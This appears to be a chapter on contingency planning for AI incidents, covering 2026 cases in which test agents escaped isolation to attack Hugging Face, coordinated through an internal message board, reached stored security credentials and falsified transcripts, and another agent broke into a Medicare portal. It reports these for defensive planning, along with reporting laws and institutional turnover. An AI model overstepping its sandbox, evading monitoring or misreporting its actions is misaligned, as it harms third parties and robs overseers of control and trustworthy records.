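Vague recommendations in an after-action report, such as "improve coordination", will probably not be carried out, because nobody can tell when they are finished. "Get the provider's weekend number by 1 March" is much better, especially if a named person is responsible for it. Before planning its next exercise, the unit should read the report on the last one. If the same faults remain, it should postpone the exercise and spend the money on fixing them.

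## Keeping people, powers and contacts ready

A fault that a unit has fixed can come back, because people leave, contracts expire and phone numbers go out of date. If 2% of the people on a contact list change jobs each month (an invented figure), about a fifth of the list will be wrong after a year. A unit that needs five of those people would then have only about a 30% chance of reaching all five. Checking the list every month would keep that chance at about 90% or higher.

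### A readiness checklist

A unit can list on one page the people, powers and contacts it keeps ready, as long as each item comes with a check that somebody could fail. The checks below are suggestions.

| Item | What must exist | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| People on call | A duty officer and a deputy at all hours, both with permission to act | Page them at a random hour each month and time the reply |
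| Contact list | A name, a deputy and a direct number at each developer, cloud provider and agency | Call a quarter of the list each week |
| Secure channels | A way to talk that doesn't depend on anyone's normal network | Hold a meeting every three months with email and office chat switched off |
| Legal authority | A draft order, an official who can sign it and a lawyer who knows it | Take a practice order from draft to signature on a Sunday |
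| Money and computing power | A budget the duty officer can spend, and the right to take over machines from other work | Spend a small sum and move one real job off a cluster |
| Information from developers | Regular reports on unreleased models and an agreed form for urgent ones | Ask each developer for a test report and time how long it takes to reach the duty officer |

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a good argument for the secure channel, because responders who discussed their plans in the office chat could have been sharing them with the attackers. According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents got into Hugging Face's internal messaging platform. They also attacked OpenAI's own systems, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring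 tool.

Responders also need tools that work in an emergency. The Record reported that Hugging Face's security team tried to use frontier models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attack events, but the models' safety filters blocked the work. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, the company ended the attack with help from an open-weight Chinese model. A planning unit should arrange access to a less restricted model in advance, or keep an open-weight one running on its own machines.

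Investigations can need a lot of computing power. By October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, using around 7,000 specialised chips, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses that outside investigators used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. A government with no computing power of its own would depend on the company it was investigating.

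### Nine days at Hugging Face

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to recognise the agents as its own, although it had received a security alert two weeks before the attack. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, in an environment that should have isolated them from the internet.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the June alert |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the ExploitGym test, and they advise that it can continue | 0 |
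| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken over an internal software service, and take it offline | 8 |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests | 10 |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | 14–16 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it | 19 |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer | 20 |
| 19 July | A new alert starts another investigation at OpenAI | 22 |
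| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and starts shutting down the tests | 23 |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and stops one more version of the research model | 32 |

The people on call in June found that the alert came from agents using the software service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. They then let the test continue. In late August OpenAI was still developing rules about which kinds of agent behaviour require escalation, so the staff probably had no written rule to apply.

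What they had learned didn't reach the leaders responsible for incident response either. When the service failed a week later, those leaders did not realise that the message board existed or that the agents' communication mattered. They had the service repaired, and testing resumed two days later. In late May, more than six weeks before the attack, another team at OpenAI had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet.

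More time went by between the two companies. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face only whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later it asked Hugging Face to replace some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also come across the address of OpenAI's software service in its own investigation. If the security teams had compared suspicious addresses in their first conversation, they might have found the link sooner. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates that conversation to 16 July, a day earlier than OpenAI does.)

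Shutting everything down took another nine days. A developer that needs this long to find every running version of a model on its own computers would struggle to trace a runaway copy on someone else's. It should therefore keep a current list of where each model is running.

This account of the delays comes from OpenAI alone, because METR studied the agents' behaviour and not the company's response. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but an earlier alert helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI is also working on ending tests automatically if nobody answers an alert soon, which would help with missed calls but not with a decision like the one in June.

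### Eighty-four days in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. In November the government published almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about its response, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to give a detailed timeline. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian's reporting, adds when the agency contacted the signals directorate and OpenAI.

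| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the breach on 18 June until OpenAI's security team had recorded it, by 12 August | 55 days |
| From that record until OpenAI's email to the government on 10 September | 29 days |
| From the email until staff at the agency, Services Australia, saw it | Almost 36 hours |
| From the email until the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate | 5 days |
| From the email until the prime minister's office knew | 9 days |
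| From the email until the agency contacted OpenAI for details | 12 days |

The first two stages add up to the 84 days that Australian politicians complained about (83 in local time, because it was already 19 June in Australia). Nobody was looking for the breach during the first 55 days, and OpenAI found it only when the Hugging Face attack led the company to review old training and testing runs. The Australian government had missed it too. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach might never have become known without the company's email.

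OpenAI chose to wait another 29 days. Kwon told the hearing that the company had wanted more of the facts first, and had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". OpenAI had reason to worry about false alarms, since it was reviewing billions of runs and eventually notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. But the agency could have started checking its own logs in August if OpenAI had sent it the portal's name and the date.

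The government's delay was shorter and would have been easier to avoid. The email arrived at 2:42 on a Thursday morning, in a public tip-off inbox that staff checked once a day. Services Australia already had a security operations centre staffed around the clock, and could have sent the tip-offs there at almost no cost. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month, but the government received no formal notice until the email.

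OpenAI's later reporting was faster. It told the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours, and Kwon credited the speed to real-time monitoring, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). This is only one case, and it came when OpenAI was under heavy public pressure.

### Planned and improvised pauses

OpenAI mostly improvised its pauses in July. It had an AI safety incident response plan, but it widened the shutdown in stages, from the ExploitGym tests on 20 July to all training and use of the research model on 25 July. A month later, it was still clarifying who could pause work, isolate systems or approve a restart.

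The August pauses were partly planned in advance, because OpenAI's framework already called for stronger safeguards as a model approached the Critical threshold. But the company had only just introduced the security controls that work on Astra had to meet.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule for suspected breaches came closer to a complete plan. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported, and OpenAI stopped the run, which fits the rule. OpenAI then also paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident it had additional safeguards. This wider pause seems to have been improvised, and outsiders would find it hard to tell when OpenAI had met its condition for ending the pause.

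An improvised pause can still be the right decision, and may suit the facts better than one planned months earlier. But it depends on what executives are willing to do at the time, so a government can't rely on it in its own plans.

### Incident reporting laws

A government unit needs to hear from developers even when they would rather wait. Several laws now require developers to report incidents, but the laws differ on what counts as an incident and on the deadline for reporting it.

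| Law | Applies from | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has happened |
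| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; the voluntary code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028, after the July 2026 postponement | National market regulators | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

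The EU AI Act has two easily confused rules on reporting serious incidents. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. Mengesha and colleagues date this duty to 2 August 2026, but it probably has little practical effect until the postponed rules for those systems apply. Developers of frontier models report under a different article, which the postponement did not change.

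These deadlines would have helped in the Medicare case, but only after OpenAI discovered the breach. Counting from 12 August, a 72-hour limit would have brought the notice forward by 26 days and a 15-day limit by 14 days. Neither would have shortened the 55 days before the discovery, so reporting laws work best alongside a duty to monitor.

California's definition of an incident is a more serious problem. Under SB 53, a theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer might therefore have no duty to report a runaway copy that was renting servers but had not yet hurt anyone. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This provision might have covered the Hugging Face agents, because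 METR found that some had falsified parts of their transcripts, but lawyers could still be disputing the question when the 15-day reporting deadline passed.

Another part of SB 53 is more useful for planning. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. The summaries give planners information about unreleased models before anything goes wrong, provided the office has someone who can understand them.

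Australia still relies on companies' discretion but plans to stop. In November 2026 its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach, including reporting deadlines and a possible offence of failing to prevent an AI model from causing harm, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. A new regulator would be able to evaluate models and impose penalties, Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports. The threat of prosecution could make a company's lawyers more cautious about reporting early. Giving companies that report on time some protection from penalties, as described in HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, is a sensible remedy.

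Voluntary access has a similar problem. METR acknowledges that its worry about discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators in future influenced some judgement calls in drafting and editing its report, although it stands by the conclusions.

### What the recipient can do with a report

Californian companies must report AI catastrophes, but SB 53 does not let the state's Office of Emergency Services order a model's shutdown. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of the law, so an opinion column in The Progressive goes too far when it argues that no government body has the power to do anything about these catastrophes. Still, a fine a year later won't stop a runaway copy of a model. The EU's AI Office can restrict a model, though it would need national authorities to act against a cloud provider.

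Mengesha and colleagues argue that reporting laws assume the recipient can work out the cause of an incident, contain it and repair the damage. They worry that a government with only some of these capacities may effectively have none. That is too pessimistic for smaller incidents, because a duty desk with no power to give orders can still compare reports. If Hugging Face had sent such a desk the suspicious addresses from the attack, and the desk had a list of developers' network addresses, it might have identified OpenAI's service within an hour. It could also have warned other possible victims.

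The unit should therefore design the reporting form around what it needs to know in the first hour. The form could ask for the model, the time, the addresses the model used, whether it is still running, and a phone number for someone who is awake. Whoever files the report can explain the cause later. A form like this would help the White House task force's work on reporting standards, as well as older proposals for a hotline and resident inspectors.

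### Contacts between institutions

Chatham House's *Breaking the Deadlock on AI Governance* (March 2026) includes the financial crisis of 2007–08 among its cases of response networks built during a crisis. In December 2007 the US Federal Reserve agreed to lend dollars to the European and Swiss central banks through currency swaps, and it later added other central banks. Six central banks kept this network ready after the crisis by turning the emergency agreements into standing ones in 2013, so they could use them immediately when markets panicked in March 2020.

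AI responders could do the same with the contacts they made in 2026. OpenAI has exchanged messages with more than 100 affected organisations. If it kept a security contact at each one and checked the list regularly, it would not have to send its next warning to a public inbox first. Mengesha's proposed register of if-then plans would extend this to organisations that have not yet had an incident.

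Secrecy hinders contacts between governments. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that allies begin by sharing scenarios, which are easier to exchange than incident reports because they contain no intelligence. Two governments could work through the runaway copy scenario together to find out which has the servers, the legal powers and the engineers, then add the right people to their contact lists.

#### The US–China channel

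Contact is hardest to arrange with a rival. In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for communicating about AI incidents, Reuters reported. The two governments also agreed to hold wider talks, with the next exchange due by November.

The channel could be very valuable in the first hours of an attack by AI agents. In RAND's Robot Insurgency games, players spent much of the first turn wondering whether China was responsible. If a developer's agents had broken into a Chinese hospital, American officials would want to say quickly that nobody had ordered it and to give Chinese defenders enough detail to stop the agents.

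Beijing would have good reason to doubt them, since a government that had ordered an attack might say the same thing. A message would be more convincing if it included facts the recipient could check, such as the addresses the agents were using, and if the two sides had already exchanged accurate reports about smaller incidents.

A contact channel also needs people who will answer it. Operators test the hotline between Washington and Moscow every hour, although leaders rarely use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A fair measure of progress on the AI channel would be whether both sides have named duty officers, agreed on what counts as an incident, and answered a practice message at night.

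### Paying for idle capacity

Keeping one desk staffed at all hours takes roughly five people, because a week has 168 hours and a person who works 40-hour weeks averages about 35 after holidays and training. At an invented cost of £100,000 per person, that is £500,000 a year for a desk whose staff may spend most nights waiting. A finance ministry would reasonably ask what other work the staff could do.

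In most cases, existing response teams could handle ordinary emergencies. A national cyber desk already answers calls at night and has contacts at the cloud providers and lawyers on call. To take AI reports as well, it might need only some training and an AI engineer on call at home. Regular use also keeps the arrangements current. When staff deal with a ransomware attack, for example, they find out which phone numbers work without needing a separate exercise.

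Computing power is even more expensive to leave idle. Reserving as much as OpenAI was using for its review would cost more than $180 million a year at the company's reported rate. A government would do better to use its machines for research and keep the right to interrupt that work, as long as it has practised doing so.

Teams that share staff may all need the same people at once. If AI agents attacked several hospitals and banks, the cyber desk would be busy helping the victims just when the planning unit needed it to search for copies of the model. Managers may also keep lending AI specialists to more routine work until the specialists have no time to maintain their tools.

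Separate capacity is therefore worth paying for only where ordinary emergencies don't use it and the government could not borrow it in time. Tools for tracing a model across data centres are a good example, as are the few engineers who can use them. The engineers could spend quiet months at a testing institute, with a written agreement that the duty officer can recall them within an hour. A draft shutdown order has few other uses, but keeping it up to date takes a lawyer only a few days a year.

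## When the institution behind the plan changes

A plan can fail because the organisation behind it has changed, even if the planning unit fixed every fault found in its last exercise. Each step depends on someone in post who knows the job, a power still in force, money still available and, usually, a partner who still cooperates. The step fails if any one of these is lost.

Four kinds of change can cause this. In a reorganisation, posts move or disappear while the same people stay in charge. New leaders or a new government may keep every post but no longer want the plan. A dispute can remove a partner even though neither organisation has changed internally. The crisis itself can also damage the institution, for example by locking staff out of their own systems. An up-to-date phone list is very useful after a reorganisation, but it doesn't help when a new minister thinks the plan is a waste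 of money.

### OpenAI's planning teams

OpenAI has had four teams whose work included some preparation for much more capable AI. It closed three of them in less than two years, and may have closed the fourth.

| Team | Dates | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Other research teams |
| AGI Readiness | Until October 2024 | Economic research went to the chief economist, and the rest to other teams, including Mission Alignment |
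| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to early 2026 | Seven employees moved to other teams, and their leader became "chief futurist" |
| Preparedness | From October 2023; disbanded in July 2026, according to the Financial Times | Leaders for separate subjects, who report to the head of safety |

OpenAI's Superalignment team had four years to work out how to make superintelligent systems safe. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and Leike complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said at the time that it was integrating the group more deeply into its research. The Obsolete Newsletter, a publication about AI and politics, cites a Fortune report that the team never received the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised it, which would mean the team lacked part of its budget long before this reorganization.

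OpenAI's AGI Readiness team ended when its senior adviser, Miles Brundage, resigned. He wanted more freedom to publish, and felt he had already told executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do. He wrote that no frontier lab, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI. He added that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree, and that being on track to be ready was a separate question. He handed some of his projects over to Joshua Achiam's new Mission Alignment team.

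Mission Alignment then lasted only about 16 months. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had moved the team's staff elsewhere. Achiam had left the company by August 2026. A project that Brundage handed to this team, however carefully, would have needed a third team within a year and a half.

These closures probably affected contingency planning to different degrees. OpenAI described Mission Alignment as "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission, according to the news site Data Phoenix. Losing such a team matters less to a duty officer than losing the people who decide whether a model is dangerous.

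#### Who led Preparedness

Aleksander Madry led Preparedness from October 2023 until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela succeeded him, then stepped down around March 2025 to become what he called an intern on a health care team. OpenAI announced neither change publicly at the time, according to the newsletter Obsolete. It doesn't seem to have named another head until February 2026, when it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* quotes him as saying there was "a lot of work to do, and not much time to do it". Scandinaro led the team for about six months.

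OpenAI had three heads of Preparedness in 33 months, with a gap of about ten months between the second and the third. If each needed two months to learn the job (an invented figure), OpenAI had an experienced head for only about 17 of those months.

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July as part of "streamlining" before a stock market listing. OpenAI denied it. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) repeated the report, then apologised for inaccurate information and said it understood that the only change was Scandinaro's departure as head. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

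As Constantin notes, neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects. Both accounts also have Scandinaro no longer running Preparedness. He stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of AI that improves itself, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, an Italian summary of the original report. The two sides mostly disagree about whether the people doing this work still count as a team.

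For anyone who relied on a plan, the important facts are the ones both sides agree on. A plan that said to call the head of Preparedness was out of date by August, whichever side was right. A cloud provider would have had trouble correcting its contact list, because OpenAI did not publicly name the executive now overseeing the work until journalists asked about the story.

The 2026 arrangement was also less new than the headlines suggested. In April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams shared the preparedness work, with separate groups for capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. In 2026, OpenAI divided the work by type of danger instead. Either division can work, but an outside partner would need to know which one OpenAI was using.

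Some evidence suggests that the work survived. Around a week after the reported break-up, OpenAI announced its first finding about Astra's cyber capability, so somebody was still comparing models with thresholds. The announcement is weaker evidence that planning for models two or three generations ahead continued, because that planning could stop without any announcement.

#### What leaves with people

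The leadership above Preparedness changed too. On 10 July 2026, news came out that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving as OpenAI merged its safety and research teams. OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face the next day. Stan reported that Saachi Jain was initially only an interim replacement, and that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader once already in the previous two years. Nothing published shows that the change slowed the response to the attack. Still, it is better to check that everyone knows whom to call in an emergency before a head of safety leaves.

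By April 2025, only two of the five technical and security leaders on OpenAI's original Safety and Security Committee still held the same or similar roles. A plan that named all five would have been out of date for most of them within a year.

An organisation can also lose knowledge of what it has promised. An anonymous former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that they "could never really tell what we had promised" or who was working on it. This is only one account, but every new leader would face the same problem. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports his view that the company fixes problems only once they appear. Whether or not he is right, his successor needs a record of what those reports committed OpenAI to do.

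Madry left OpenAI in May 2026 and announced his return on 19 October, according to La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026). He will work with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on the pace and implications of AI progress. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) points out that his return gives OpenAI someone with direct experience of its framework while it deals with its first Critical model. This is good for OpenAI, but few planning units can expect their founder to return during a crisis.

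### Governments that close, rename or empty their units

Governments change more abruptly than companies because elections can replace the whole leadership in a day. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs, security and safety test results. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and a planning unit that relied on those reports would have lost its legal right to them.

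The US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration created in the Commerce Department, lasted longer. In June 2025 the new administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and put more emphasis on innovation and national security. It still tests models with developers' agreement, so most of its testing skill survived the change of purpose, but the legal duty to report did not. Developers' current month of early access depends on Executive Order 14409, which a president could revoke in the same way.

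The White House has reorganized its pandemic planning several times. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the National Security Council set up a directorate for global health security. John Bolton, then national security adviser, closed it in May 2018 and merged its work with that of officials who dealt with weapons of mass destruction. In 2020 Beth Cameron, who had once led the directorate, argued that its absence had slowed the response to COVID-19. Tim Morrison, who ran the merged group, replied that combining the experts had made them stronger. The dispute remains unresolved because there is no way to test how the response would have gone with the old directorate in place.

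Biden restored the directorate, and Congress later created the permanent pandemic preparedness office that Wasil and colleagues used as a model for an AI unit. The law kept that office in existence, but press reports in 2025 described it as largely unstaffed.

A long history gives a planning unit little protection from closure. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which had studied long-term military competition since 1973, is one of the closest precedents for a unit that plans for capabilities nobody yet has. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to close it and reassign its staff. He also asked for a plan to rebuild it around his own priorities. A new leader may object to a unit's conclusions or loyalties but still accept that somebody should do its work.

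#### A unit can fade without anyone closing it

The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division oversees how the armed forces use AI today, so it is not a contingency planning unit. Its staffing still provides the best recent figures on how a small specialist unit can shrink. The Pentagon authorised ten posts for the division in 2023. By February 2026, three of them were filled, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

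The department had 378 reported uses of AI by then. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* found that the staff shortage limited how far the division's parent office could implement the guidelines. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 strategy were still incomplete. Seven posts out of ten were empty, and officials said they were unlikely to fill them while their office was being restructured. The restructuring could excuse a few weeks' delay in hiring, but it is a poor reason to leave that many posts empty.

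Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) adds that the council meant to coordinate this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Its organisers had been busy with other tasks, including guidance on generative AI. Meanwhile, officials from four parts of the Pentagon had problems that they thought more collaboration could have helped with. The council had no charter specifying how often it had to meet.

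#### The November 2026 midterms

The midterm elections on 3 November 2026 affect planning mainly through Congress, which approves budgets, questions officials and can give a temporary unit a basis in law. The president did not change, so the White House task force and the testing centre stayed under the same leadership.

A new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027. Four weeks later, it is due to receive the report of the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee, which the previous Congress requested. Some of the members and staff who wanted it may have left by then. The White House task force's term ends less than two weeks after the report is due. Anyone who wants a permanent successor to the task force should therefore brief the new committees in January, while officials are still in post to answer questions.

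### When partners fall out

Most AI plans assume that developers and the government will cooperate in an emergency. Anthropic and the Pentagon showed in early 2026 how quickly that cooperation can become doubtful.

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, giving some agencies six months to make the transition. Hegseth moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would also discourage military contractors from using its models. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

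The dispute was about how the government could use AI, not about runaway models, but it could still have damaged an emergency plan. A response team that used Anthropic's models to analyse logs would have had to find a substitute within months. Anthropic's lawyers might also have wanted to check anything its engineers sent to a government it was suing, and even an hour's delay would be serious if a model were copying itself.

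The relationship survived in some areas. By October, the Commerce Department's voluntary reviews included Anthropic's top models, and the company had signed the White House accord. This suggests that a plan should use a channel as far as possible from contracts and politics, such as one between two technical teams. The plan should also assume that this channel could close. A government needs at least two developers that can help it analyse an escaped model, and a developer needs a government contact outside the department that buys its products.

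The two sides could go further and agree in writing that emergency reports will continue during any dispute, and that neither will use their contents in an unrelated lawsuit. The agreement would be easy to reach while relations are good, but once the two sides are in court, each will wonder what the other hopes to gain from it.

Disputes can also arise between a company and its own employees. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in September 2026, saying they had broken clear rules on sensitive information. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that one of them had been told of a "breach of trust" over contact with an outsider through unsanctioned channels. The three dispute OpenAI's account and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the case shows that a plan that relies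 on employees to warn someone outside the company has to give them an approved way to do it.

### When the crisis damages the responders

Planners tend to assume that a crisis will leave their own organisation intact. On 6 April 2020 doctors moved Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, into intensive care with COVID-19, the disease his government was trying to contain. Britain has no automatic successor for a prime minister who is too ill to work. Johnson had asked Dominic Raab, the foreign secretary, to stand in for him and chair meetings, but there was some doubt about how much authority Raab had to make large decisions.

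An AI crisis is more likely to begin with the computers. In 2017 the NotPetya malware wiped machines across Maersk, the Danish shipping company. Around 150 servers controlled access to Maersk's network, and the company kept them synchronised so that any one could replace another. The malware destroyed almost all of them at once. The journalist Andy Greenberg later reported that one copy of their data survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected the office there before the attack. Maersk's staff had to carry the data to Britain to rebuild the network.

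One disconnected copy of a response plan can be more useful to a planning unit than 150 connected copies. If the plan is kept on the developer's internal site, staff could be unable to read it during a model's escape, or the escaping model could read it first. This risk is fairly practical, since OpenAI's agents could reach the company's stored secrets in July.

Crises also exhaust people and damage trust. Experts work through several nights and then resign, lawyers tell witnesses not to talk to one another, and politicians look for somebody to blame. Robinson cited the Hugging Face attack when explaining why he left OpenAI. A team may therefore be weaker in its second emergency than in its first, even if the first went well.

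### Ways to protect the work

A law gives a unit the strongest formal protection, but a law that creates a unit may not protect its staffing. Congress created the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office in 1983. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and, within seven days, to end its contractor support. He expected to save $300 million a year. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that the cuts went through in stages until November, when a clause in a temporary funding law stopped such dismissals across the government. Staffing then partly recovered.

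Laws can protect reporting lines. In *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*, the Congressional Research Service describes how the Pentagon created a chief AI officer through a 2021 memo. Under the memo, the department's data officer would work with the new office but keep reporting through the chief information officer, as a statute required. The AI officer had no such protection and originally reported to the deputy secretary, but in 2025 the Pentagon moved that office under its head of research and engineering.

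The ethical guidelines that the Responsible AI Division promotes are also in a memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, told reporters that the department has signalled that people should follow the memo, but that it is not a formal instruction, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). A planning law should be more specific, and could list the unit's duties, set a minimum number of filled posts and say whom the unit can report to directly.

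Developers' plans could also get a legal basis. Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that Pachocki has written that voluntary documents such as OpenAI's framework may eventually need to become widely mandated standards, perhaps with outside auditors. That would make it harder for a new chief executive to drop a commitment, but it could also make a badly written one hard to fix. The law should therefore require a clear response to each danger and leave the technical details to rules that regulators can update.

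Multi-year funding helps with slow work. If tracing tools take 18 months to build and the budget lasts 12, the engineers have to ask for more money before they have anything to show. A three-year grant avoids this. But funding alone does not fill posts, as the Pentagon division's seven vacancies show, and a promise of resources can go unmet without any announcement, as the one made to Superalignment apparently did. The unit should have a delivery date for each post and each block of computing power, and tell its board or legislature when a date is missed.

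This is one reason for duties to report outside the organisation. GAO did its review because a Senate committee asked for it. Without that request, the public might never have learned about the empty posts or the council that stopped meeting. But the review was slow, and GAO did not publish its February staffing figure until October. It would be simpler and faster to require the unit to tell a named outsider whenever a key post has been empty for 30 days.

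Outside evaluators could take on this role at developers. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

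The four months matter more for continuity than the exact level of access. Evaluators who leave in the spring can't notice if a new head drops half the plan in the autumn. A second short visit a year later, using the first report, would be more useful than a longer first visit.

Naming successors takes far fewer resources. OpenAI rotates the leadership of its Safety Advisory Group every year, partly to combine continuity with fresh views. A predictable handover date lets the outgoing chair spend a month working with the next one. Successors should work in a different building from the person they would replace, and preferably on a different team, because a reorganisation that removes a post often removes its deputy as well.

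Copies of the plan held elsewhere cost even less, and they are the only one of these protections that works well when an attack has taken over the network. A regulator, an outside law firm or an allied government could hold a sealed copy. The copy should include the reasons for each decision as well as the phone numbers, because a new leader who doesn't know why the deadline is 30 minutes may change it to a day. The main danger is theft, since an attacker could learn from the plan exactly what the defenders will do, so the unit might give each partner only the pages that concern it.

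### When a unit should end

A unit that nobody can close may continue long after it stops being useful. It can keep preparing for outdated scenarios, defend thresholds that no longer make sense and use money that a better unit needs. Its leaders also have an interest in believing that the danger is growing. New governments are entitled to change priorities, and giving a planning unit too much protection could let the previous government overrule the voters.

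Merging can also spread skill. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Pentagon's AI office, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that moving the office into research and engineering had helped it work much more quickly. Some analysts had predicted that the move would sideline it. Mapes was defending his own department, and adopting AI quickly is a different aim from being ready for an emergency, but his account is consistent with the case for embedded planners.

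GAO's findings suggest the opposite, because officials gave the restructuring that Mapes praised as their reason for leaving oversight posts empty. Both accounts can be true, since a merger can help an office's main work while leaving its smaller jobs, which almost always include contingency planning, short of resources.

It makes sense, then, to protect the duties more strongly than the unit. A leader should be free to close a planning team after publishing a list of everything it did, with a new owner for each item. Three months later, someone outside the organisation should call the new owners and ask them to describe their part. They will find this easy if the merger has spread the skill, but if four of ten don't know they have the job, the organisation has unintentionally cut its planning.

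A law creating a unit could also have it expire after, say, five years unless the legislature renews it. The unit would then last through at least one American presidential election, and its supporters would have to show what it had achieved to get it renewed.

### One plan through all four changes

Suppose an American plan for a runaway copy has five lines. The table gives an invented example of how each change could break each line.

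| Line of the plan | Reorganisation | New leaders | Dispute | Damage in the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's head of Preparedness calls the task force | The post no longer exists | The task force has closed | Lawyers must approve the call | Attackers are listening |
| Government testers check the developer's logs | The testers have moved and lost their access | Their new mission leaves nobody on call | The developer stops sharing logs | The model has altered the logs |
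| An official uses an executive order to make the cloud provider cut off the copy | The signing power stayed with the old post | The president has revoked the order | The provider goes to court | The official is in hospital |
| The developer's engineers look for other copies | They now work in three teams | A new chief executive has moved them to products | The government won't let them into its networks | Their tools were on the damaged network |
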